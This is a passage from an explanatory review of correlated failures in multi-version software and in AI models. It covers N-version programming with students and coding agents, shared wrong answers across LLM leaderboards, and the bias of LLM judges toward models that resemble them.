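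The best evidence in the exchange comes from a separate experiment led by NASA, in which one of the critics took part. Four universities produced 20 programs with a development method close to the one UCLA recommended, and those programs also failed the test of independence. Neither side had much evidence about professional programmers, because all of these experiments relied on students. Knight and Leveson do report that one participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a student who had none.

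They did not conclude that voting is useless. The average program in their experiment failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average majority vote of three failed on about 40. Their published failure counts imply that the vote would have failed on only about one if the programmers' errors had been independent. The human hierarchy in Leike and colleagues' company analogy therefore has shared blind spots too, and differs from a stack of AI models only in degree.

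### Why independent authors fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programmers who never communicate can still write programs whose failures are correlated. They consider all the programmers who could have written the program and define θ(x) as the share whose version would fail on input x. This share is near zero for easy inputs and high for difficult ones.

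Now draw two programmers at random and independently. On a given input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system will meet gives

**P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).**

The term (E[θ])², the average failure rate squared, is how often both programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. It is positive unless every input is equally difficult, which hardly ever happens. Two programs written by different people will therefore, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts, even though neither influenced the other.

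Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 1%, and 10% are hard, with θ = 50%. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. If failures were independent, both programs would fail on 0.35% of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.51%, about seven times as many. When one program fails, the other also fails with probability 2.51/5.9, or about 43%, because the input was probably hard. The error correlation is Var(θ) divided by E[θ](1 − E[θ]), which is 0.39 here.

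Even when programs rarely fail, assuming that they fail independently can greatly underestimate how many versions a majority vote needs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no program fails on about 99% of the inputs, at most 10% of programs fail on any one input, and the average program fails only twice in 10,000 runs. For the vote to fail less than once in a billion runs, five versions would be enough if errors were independent, but seventeen are needed because some inputs are harder than others. If more than half of the population of programs fails on some inputs, adding versions makes the vote worse on those inputs, just as adding voters does in Condorcet's theorem when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

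θ depends on the population of programmers or runs it describes. For human programmers, it reflects what people in general find hard. For runs of one AI model, θ(x) is the share of runs that fail on x. Of two inputs that half of all programmers get wrong, every run of the model may fail on one and no run on the other. If the runs are perfect copies, θ is always 0 or 1, so θ² equals θ. Using a single model thus adds to the variance in θ that uneven difficulty already produces. Researchers who compare the answers of different models disagree about how much each source contributes.

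### Doing better than independence

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the theory to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the probability that both versions fail becomes E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

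In a hypothetical set of contracts, half the flaws are arithmetical and half are legal. An accountant misses 10% of the arithmetical flaws and 30% of the legal ones, and a lawyer misses 30% and 10%. Each misses 20% overall, so a pair would miss 4% if their errors were independent. Two accountants miss 5%, while an accountant and a lawyer miss 3%. An accountant is therefore better paired with a lawyer than with another accountant, even though the lawyer is no more accurate overall.

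This is possible in theory, but it depends on the methods having opposite weaknesses. Different methods with the same weaknesses give no benefit. Littlewood and Miller also found no simple rule for dividing methods among three versions under majority voting, because the best division depends on constraints that nobody can check in practice.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies this reasoning to a model that writes code and a second one that checks it. It proposes a measurable ratio, the checker's miss rate on the writer's flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. If a checker misses 20% of flaws that people planted but 45% of those that the writer produced, the ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a ratio below 1 is the favourable case that Littlewood and Miller describe. Using another company's checker may not bring the ratio down to 1, because companies train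 their models on much of the same public code. Conventional analysis tools and formal proofs do not depend on that training, but they help only with the kinds of flaw they cover.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Until recently, few projects could afford several versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that lets the model edit files and run code. They used five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each combination they tested to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in total. Twelve attempts produced no program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer in the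 acceptance test, which left 48 programs.

These programs then ran on a million random inputs, and 27 of the programs never failed. If failures were independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about 115 inputs, but Ron and colleagues counted 429. Shape of Code recounted the results separately for each language and got somewhat different numbers, but in every language programs failed together many times as often as expected.

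Changing the harness or the language did little to reduce correlated failures. Among programs that failed at least once, Ron and colleagues could compare 158 pairs from different harnesses. In 87 of these pairs (55%), both programs failed on exactly the same inputs (φ = 1), compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same harness. However, 32% of the different-harness pairs had no positive correlation, compared with 12% of the same-harness pairs.

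Most of the overlap comes from one geometric calculation. Two of the 15 launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. The first circle can be much larger than the second when the triangle is long and flat. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks like a mathematical mistake, much like the missing 180-degree angle in 1986. They do identify one real ambiguity, about which of two equivalent angles to compare. A clearer specification would probably have prevented that error but not the circle mistake.

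### How much voting helped the agents

Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible votes of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The average hides large differences between trios. Ron and colleagues' totals match, to the second decimal place, a pool in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, presumably because of the circle mistake. In such a pool, the 5,406 trios with at least two of those 18 programs would still fail on all 419 inputs after voting, while almost all the other trios would never fail.

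One very bad program also inflates the gain from voting. It failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, the average program fails about 173 times, and by the same reconstruction the average vote of three would fail about 123 times, an improvement of less than a third. Voting therefore protects well against one agent's unusual failure but much less well against a mistake that more than a third of the pool makes. Even a vote of nine programs from this pool would be wrong on those 419 inputs about 19% of the time.

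*The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) argues that groups of AI agents that approve actions by vote should be designed around how much of the voting weight can land on a single wrong answer. Counting the different providers or prompts in a group doesn't reveal that.

The two experiments used the same specification and the same number of inputs, so it is tempting to compare them directly.

| Per million inputs | Students (Knight and Leveson) | Coding agents (Ron and colleagues) |
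|---|---|---|
| Programs in the pool | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs where two or more fail, if independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Inputs where two or more fail, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of a vote of three, observed | about 40 | 131 |
| Average failures of a vote of three, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

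The agents wrote better programs on average, but the students' programs gained much more from voting and had fewer failures after it. The students' mistakes were spread over more inputs, while the agents' were concentrated on a few hundred. This suggests that the blind spots of models of different makes are more alike than those of people, at least for this task. The comparison is fragile because it rests on one specification and on one mistake that happened to be common among the agents. Shape of Code also notes that later experiments with people had much lower error rates than the 1986 one, so the students may not represent human programmers well. Ron and colleagues ran each combination of harness, model and language only once, and they expect another run to change the exact counts.

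### Model, language and prompt

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) varied the conditions separately in a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust). They used three prompting styles: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and style. The models ranged from small open ones, such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder, to GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek v3.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku. None was among the largest models of its time, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

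Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41% of programs that failed a few basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. They scored each pair by how many standard deviations its number of shared failures was above the number expected by chance. For example, if one program fails four of a problem's ten tests and another fails five, chance alone would give them 4 × 5/10 = 2 shared failures on average. If they actually shared four, the score would be about 2.4. The average score over all pairs was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. On ordinary inputs, about two thirds of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance.

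The chance figure treats all tests as equally difficult, so the score includes the overlap that Eckhardt and Lee describe as well as any overlap due to the models' shared origins. Separating the edge cases from the ordinary tests reduces this problem but does not remove it. Ambiguity is less likely to explain the shared failures here than in the 1986 task, because contest problems have precise statements and a single correct behaviour.

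Nogueira and colleagues simulated majority votes to measure how much the overlap reduces the benefit of combining programs. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what independent errors would have produced. With five programs, independent errors would have given a reliability of roughly 0.95.

The fraction depends on what the versions in a vote have in common.

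| What the versions share or vary | All the same, three versions | At least two different, three versions | All the same, five versions | At least two different, five versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| Prompting style | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

The choice of model mattered most, the language made some difference and the prompting style made hardly any, even though one style explicitly asked for unusual solutions. All twelve models gained more from voting with other models than with further samples of themselves. If the weak effect of prompts carries over to reviewing, giving copies of one model different instructions will do little to make their mistakes differ. Whether it does is uncertain because these models were writing programs, not judging them. Tests of prompt changes in panels of judges give more direct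 evidence.

The benefit of combining models depends on which ones are combined. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair. Three-version votes combining them achieved 59% of the gain expected if failures were independent, and five-version votes achieved 69%. Weak models tended to fail alike, and five-version votes combining Ministral 3 and the smallest Qwen Coder were less reliable than their members were on average. Stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. According to *The Honest Quorum Problem*, an earlier study, Code Triangle, found that model-written programs had clustered errors and that mixing models made the results more robust.

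The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS scored alone. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise developers to test their best single model before paying for several models to vote. The advice applies less clearly to evaluation levels in series, where weak evaluators cannot outvote a strong one that has caught a flaw.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 partly correct programs by hand to find out whether programs that failed different tests had different faults. Often they had the same one. In one problem, about connecting values on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 distinct patterns, but most of them had the same fault. They relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. Test results alone would have made these mistakes look more varied than they were. In another problem, many programs counted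 step by step where a simple formula would do, and they ran out of time on large inputs. Four of the models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none.

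## Wrong answers shared by hundreds of models

Comparing programs is slow because someone has to generate and run every version. Multiple-choice answers are easier to compare. Public leaderboards for language models often record each model's answer to each question, so researchers can count how often hundreds of models give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), and also studied how models rate job applicants, a task closer to everyday evaluation.

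Their first set of answers comes from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. It covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Individuals made many of these models by retraining someone else's, and Kim and colleagues kept at most five per individual so that no one person's models would dominate. The second set comes from HELM, a Stanford University project, and covers 71 models from 15 companies on 14,042 questions with four options. Both sets draw on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in subjects such as law, history and computer science. For the third set, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fits each of 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of these 1,800 pairs by hand.

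### Counting identical mistakes

How often two models choose the same option is a poor measure of their shared mistakes, because two good models agree mostly by being right. On HELM, a typical pair chooses the same option on about 69% of questions. The accuracies of the two models, together with whether one company made both, explain about 87% of the variation in this agreement rate. Ranking pairs by overall agreement would mostly rank them by accuracy.

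Kim and colleagues therefore look only at questions both models get wrong and count how often the two choose the same wrong option. On HELM, each question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, the number of options varies. A question with k options has a chance level of 1/(k − 1), which averages 0.127 across all the questions.

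| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Agreement expected by chance when both are wrong | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Average agreement observed when both are wrong | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Pairs above the chance level | 100% | 97.5% |

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, had already applied the same measure to 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam. The median pair's agreement was 13 standard deviations above chance, and even the least similar pair's was about 3 above.

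The measure shows how alike two models' mistakes are, but not how often both models are wrong. Two models that are both wrong on only ten questions score 1.0 if their wrong answers match on all ten. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues also divide the number of identical wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one of the two models got wrong, which gives about 0.24 on both leaderboards. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the same ratio, but takes five answers per question from each model so that one lucky or unlucky run matters less. This ratio suits layered evaluation better because it also counts the mistakes that only one of the two models makes, which a second level could catch.

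Résumés have no correct option, so for them Kim and colleagues subtract the human rating from each model's rating and correlate the differences. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation is about 0.65. This number is harder to interpret than the other two because the same human rating enters both differences. If the person scored an applicant two points too low, that adds two points to every model's difference. Even if the models' own errors were independent, the correlation would be 0.5 if the human rater's errors were as large as each model's. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are subjective, and some of the 0.65 probably comes from the rater's errors.

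### What makes two models agree

Kim and colleagues ran a regression to find out which pairs of models share the most mistakes. It estimates how much each feature of a pair adds to the agreement while the other features stay fixed. The starting value in the table is for two models of average accuracy from different companies (and, on Hugging Face, with different architectures). For the résumés, accuracy means how closely a model's ratings follow the human ones, and the values are correlations.

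| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (could be chance) |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.136 | +0.086 |
| Variation explained | 34% | 61% | 42% |

The starting values are the most important numbers in this table because they show that two models with neither a company nor an architecture in common already agree far more than chance. On HELM, sharing a company adds two percentage points, whereas high accuracy in both models adds almost fourteen. This evidence suggests that a developer who replaces a second copy of its own model with an equally strong model from a competitor would remove only part of the overlap.

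The 7.6-point effect of a shared architecture probably understates the effect of shared weights, because the architecture labels in the Hugging Face data are broad. The label for Llama, Meta's model family, also covers Falcon 3 models and a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which other developers trained separately. The label for Qwen 2 covers dozens of retrained versions of a few Qwen models. The 7.6 points are therefore an average over near-copies and models that share only a design. One pair on HELM gives an idea of the size of the shared-weights effect. Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which builds on a text-only Llama model, chose the same wrong option as Llama 3.1 70B on 97% of the questions that both missed.

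The accuracy effect depends on how one measures overlap. When Kim and colleagues divide by all the questions that at least one model missed, the effect remains on HELM. On Hugging Face, the accuracy of a single model then makes no difference, and two weak models exceed the usual overlap by as much as two strong ones do. The Hugging Face data therefore give stronger support to the claim that models of similar accuracy make similar mistakes than to the claim that mistakes converge as models improve, which researchers still dispute. The tiny reported standard errors probably overstate the precision, because the 60,726 pairs on Hugging Face come from only 349 models, each of which appears in 348 pairs.

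About two thirds of the variation on Hugging Face and two fifths on HELM remain unexplained. The most striking pair on HELM shows how much these features can miss. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions. On those roughly 3,100 questions they chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time, differing on only about four. Their agreement over all the questions was higher still. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two. A customer who used the Google model at one level and the Writer model at the next would in practice have had the same evaluator at both, and could have discovered this only by comparing their answers.

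### Wrong keys and tempting options

Some of the agreement may come from errors in the exams. If the answer key is wrong and two models both know the true answer, both are marked as making the same mistake. Bradley found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 of his models missed. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option. In six of the seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. The Hugging Face questions match MMLU-Pro in number and format, so the same faults probably affect Kim and colleagues' data. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that later benchmarks contain faulty answer keys from MMLU-Pro, so switching to a newer exam doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

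Wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain the whole result. If models agreed perfectly on questions with a wrong key and only at the chance level on the rest, the average agreement of 0.60 on HELM would require wrong keys on 40% of the questions that both models in a typical pair miss, and the average of 0.42 on Hugging Face would require 34%. Rates that high are hard to believe for widely used exams, and Bradley regards wrong keys as exceptional.

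Wrong answer keys could distort the accuracy effect much more easily. Suppose 240 of the 12,032 questions have a wrong key and both models give the true answer to all of them. If the two models are both marked wrong on 4,600 questions, about the median in Bradley's data, the miskeyed questions make up 5% of these shared errors, and chance agreement on the rest brings total agreement to 17%. If two stronger models share only 1,000 errors, the miskeyed questions make up 24% of them, and total agreement rises to 34%. The stronger pair's agreement would be twice as high even though their real mistakes were no more alike.

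Exam writers also try to make the wrong options plausible, so random choice among them is a weak baseline. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores how some wrong options are closer to the truth than others. They have no comparable data for people, so it is unclear how often two students who miss the same question would choose the same option. Models also favour certain positions, such as the first option. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, instead of assuming that every wrong option is equally likely. This test is fairer, but GPT-4.1 and one of the Claude models shared only 12 wrong answers, and the excess agreement was not statistically significant.

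When evaluators share a mistake, the reason often doesn't affect whether a flaw gets through. If a tempting option misleads both the first and second evaluators, the flaw passes both levels, even if most people would have made the same mistake. The reason does matter for choosing a remedy, because a third model will help little if the question itself is misleading.

### A judge that has no answer key

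Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to judge the others. The judges were each company's most accurate model on HELM and the most accurate model of each architecture on Hugging Face. The judge's own answers served as the answer key, so the model being judged, the target, was marked correct whenever it chose the same option as the judge.

Such a judge makes an error in the target's favour when both models give the same wrong answer. It makes an error against the target when the target is right and the judge is wrong. When both are wrong in different ways, the judge rejects the target's answer, which is the proper result, although the judge does not know the truth either. The target's score therefore differs from its true accuracy by

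**inflation = P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(target right, judge wrong).**

In an invented exam of 1,000 four-option questions, a judge is right on 850. A weaker target is right on 600. It shares 120 of the judge's 150 errors and is right on the other 30, so the judge and target are both right on 570 questions. A stronger target is right on 950. It shares 40 of the judge's errors and is right on the other 110, so the judge and target are both right on 840.

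| Target | How often shared errors are identical | True score | Both right | Same wrong answer | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 33% (chance) | 600 | 570 | 40 | 610 |
| Weaker model | 60% (HELM average) | 600 | 570 | 72 | 642 |
| Weaker model, close relative of the judge | 95% | 600 | 570 | 114 | 684 |
| Stronger model | 60% | 950 | 840 | 24 | 864 |
| Perfect copy of the judge | 100% | 850 | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

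The true gap between the stronger and the weaker model is 350 points, but the judge's scores put it at 222. The stronger model loses 86 points because the judge gives no credit for correct answers that it mistakes for wrong ones. If the weaker model is a close relative of the judge, the measured gap shrinks to 180. A perfect copy of the judge gets full marks, so it ranks above a model that is actually ten percentage points better.

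The net inflation also doesn't show how many wrong answers the judge passes. The judge passes 72 of the weaker model's 400 wrong answers (a miss rate of 18%), 114 of the close relative's 400 (28.5%), and 24 of the stronger model's 50 (48%). The rate is highest for the stronger model because the few questions that a strong model gets wrong tend to be ones that the judge gets wrong too.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern on both leaderboards. Every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. Some judges inflated the scores of models from their own company noticeably more. The inflation is evidence that errors overlap. If the errors of judge and target were independent, and wrong answers were chosen at random from the three wrong options, the formula would give a negative number for every target that scores above 25%, the score of blind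 guessing. The weaker model in the example would get 530 points instead of 600. The inflation doesn't show why errors overlap, because questions that are hard for every model would also produce it.

Any imperfect judge compresses scores to some extent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its scores are too high for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for those above. A developer who knows these two error rates could correct for them, but one pair of rates may not fit every model. In the invented exam above, a single judge passes 18% of the weaker model's wrong answers and 48% of the stronger model's. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating a model used as a judge against trusted answers, separately for each model it grades.

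The experiment describes judges that solve the task first, but many judges in practice read the target's reasoning and never write down an answer of their own. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tests judges that solve the task first and finds that they recognise wrong answers much better when they know the right one. When a judge is confident in a wrong answer of its own, it rejects correct answers.

### Employers with correlated judgments

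Kim and colleagues used the résumé ratings to simulate a job market in which employers let models choose whom to interview. Applicants whom one employer rejects can try another, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. Each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. The 20 employers therefore gave applicants about the same chance of at least one interview as five or six independent employers would.

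The figure overstates the harm, because some applicants suit none of the jobs and good evaluators should agree on that. A second simulation therefore used the hand-rated résumés and let each employer hire one person. When all employers used the same model, the best applicants were less likely to find a job than under any other arrangement of models. Employers did best with the latest model from each of five companies. Those models were more correlated with each other than a random selection was, but their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Like Nogueira and colleagues' advice on voting programs, this suggests that a weaker model is rarely worth adding only because it is different.

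### The same question with models from 2026

Kim and colleagues presented their study in July 2025, but the models they tested are older. The oldest on HELM include GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant, and the newest include the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Hugging Face set and the résumé test extend to Llama 3.3, from the end of 2024. Most leading models now reason at length before they answer, but hardly any of the models in the study do.

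In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues published *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a test of 15 newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It includes 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, which law students and lawyers wrote and experts reviewed. The models answered in Spanish without internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 90.5%, and Cohere's Command R scored lowest, at 57.7%. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option.

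That number is not directly comparable with the much lower 60% on HELM. Manrique and colleagues do not explain the calculation, but the 87% seems to be the share of the failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. *ADAGE* (2026), a multiple-choice test about proverbs, uses a measure of this kind and reports 65% for Arabic, against a chance level of 33%. The true chance level is higher when few models fail. If two models guess among three wrong options, the most popular option gets both answers a third of the time and one of the two otherwise, which averages 67%. A question that only one model misses counts as 100%. The 87% is therefore evidence of shared mistakes, but it exaggerates how many there are.

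A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost ten points above their average of 74.6%, so it would help a user who didn't know which model was best. If the models had made independent mistakes, a majority of them would have been right about 98% of the time.

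Manrique and colleagues also point out that 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, and they conclude that the models collectively know the answer. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions, so the figure is not evidence of collective knowledge. They also found that models group by strength and not by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, their grouping uses overall agreement, which puts strong models together simply because they get the same questions right.

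Some of the questions were also faulty. Every model missed the same five. One of these, and another that only one model answered correctly, refer to a document that the models never saw. A further question has an option that reads "thirty percent (10%)". These faults are too few to explain the gap of more than 13 points between the actual vote and an independent one. Hard questions and tempting options could explain more of it.

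Other recent work, on different tasks, also suggests that using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies, acting as judges, made errors with a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among judges from Google's Gemini family. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, contrary to its hypothesis, an auditor from another family did not share fewer errors with the judge it checked. The two different judges with the most similar errors in that study were a Gemma model and a Qwen model, which come from different companies. Their errors were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 misjudge the same factual statements more often than chance predicts.

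Models also share errors when they sort texts into categories, a task without the tempting wrong options of an exam. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares six models that classified tweets for a political study. For an average pair of models, 52% of the errors fell on the same tweets, compared with about 13% if the errors were independent. Vague categories or mistaken human labels could explain part of this overlap. In another of the paper's datasets, the pairs with the most similar errors each consisted of one model run with two different prompts.

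Manrique and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 grade free-text answers from all the models, including itself, against reference answers written by legal experts. With these references, the judge did not have to treat its own mistakes as correct answers. People graded a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's scores or the models' names. GPT-5.4 was stricter than they were by about half a point out of five on other models' answers and by 0.7 points on its own. It showed no favouritism towards itself, though the sample had only about 21 answers per model.

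## Whether more capable models make more similar mistakes

A developer will usually want its strongest model at every level, so it matters whether strong models have more similar blind spots than weak ones. Kim and colleagues' regressions did not settle this, because the effect of accuracy held on one leaderboard but disappeared on the other under a different measure. Goel and colleagues studied the question directly, which required a measure of similarity that does not rise merely because both models are accurate.

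### From error consistency to CAPA

They started from error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. Observed agreement is the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong. Expected agreement is the same share for two independent models with the same accuracies. Error consistency divides the excess by the largest excess possible:

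**error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

Suppose two models each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 810 questions and both wrong on 10, so expected agreement is 82%. Now suppose both are right on 850 and both wrong on 50, and each makes another 50 mistakes alone. Observed agreement is then 90%, and error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. When two models are equally accurate, as here, error consistency equals φ.

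Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score of 1. Goel and colleagues' measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts only identical answers as agreement and adjusts the agreement expected by chance accordingly. On four-option questions, two independent models that are both wrong choose the same option a third of the time, which lowers expected agreement in the example to 81.3%. If the models chose the same wrong option on 30 of their 50 shared errors, observed agreement is 88% and CAPA is 0.36. If they did so on all 50, CAPA is 0.46.

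CAPA also uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. A model that puts 51% on one option and 49% on another is nearly identical to a model with the two figures reversed, although their top answers differ. CAPA therefore uses the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew at random from its own probabilities. This chance is the sum of the products of the two models' probabilities for each option, averaged over the questions. The average probability on the correct option replaces accuracy in the expected agreement. CAPA ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 for independent models.

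This refinement can give two identical models a CAPA of 0. Suppose a model puts 70% on the correct answer to every two-option question. Its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, and the expected agreement is also 58%. If models hedge less as they improve, CAPA could therefore rise even though they miss the same questions as before. Goel and colleagues found much the same upward trend when they calculated CAPA from top answers alone, so reduced hedging is unlikely to be the main cause of the trend.

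### The trend across 130 models

Goel and colleagues used data on 130 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, ranging from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to Llama 3.3 70B. The questions come from MMLU-Pro and from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They split the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the models in its group from other developers. They excluded pairs from the same developer because a developer often builds one model from another.

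Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests. This held in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where results are noisier because each task has at most 250 questions. Error consistency also rose, but a measure that compares the probability distributions without adjusting for accuracy showed no clear trend.

The smallest models do little better than guessing on ten-option questions, and guesses rarely coincide, so some of the rise at the lower end of this range may only reflect models moving from guessing to systematic errors. Comparing groups of different accuracy is also difficult. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that the same level of agreement can correspond to very different underlying correlations at different approval rates, and recommends measuring correlation separately on good and bad items.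 Flawed items matter most for layered evaluation, but CAPA pools them with the rest.

Goel and colleagues looked at three possible explanations for the trend, including question difficulty. To test difficulty, they sorted the questions by the share of models that answered correctly. Average similarity was about the same at every difficulty level and only slightly higher for the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend. But these averages combine all five accuracy groups, so they show only that some similarity remains among equally hard questions, not that it still rises with accuracy.

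Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the trend steeper. Goel and colleagues suggest this is because developers use similar instruction data. To test the effect of architecture, they compared a Falcon model built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, with transformers of similar size and accuracy.

| CAPA between | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
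|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

The paper concludes that architecture probably matters less than training data and fine-tuning. Instruction tuning has the largest effect here, quadrupling the Falcon transformer's similarity to Llama. But the instruction-tuned Mamba model is about 60% less similar to Llama and Mistral than its transformer counterpart is. This difference is sizeable, but it comes from a single Mamba model with 7 billion parameters.

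### Judges and teachers that resemble the models they work with

Goel and colleagues also tested whether similarity biases a judge. Nine judges used only their own knowledge to grade 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. Each model's accuracy and its CAPA similarity to each judge came from the multiple-choice version of the same questions. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

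Across all the models, a judge's scores correlated with its similarity to the model it was grading at 0.84 on average. Some of this reflects real quality, because good models resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it stayed statistically significant for all nine judges and tended to be stronger for the smaller ones. Leaving the judge itself off the leaderboard, the usual precaution, is therefore not enough. These results don't prove that similarity causes the bias. Proving that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

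Similarity also matters in weak-to-strong training, where a larger model (the student) learns from labels produced by a smaller, specialised one (the teacher) and can end up better than it. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The students began at 75.1% accuracy and gained 7.4 points on average, while their teachers were 4.1 points above the students' starting level. Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to the teacher (similarity and gain had a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap). The trained students were also right on 42% of the items that the teacher got right but the student would have got wrong even after training on correct answers, so they apparently picked up knowledge they had lacked.

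### Difficulty as a rival explanation

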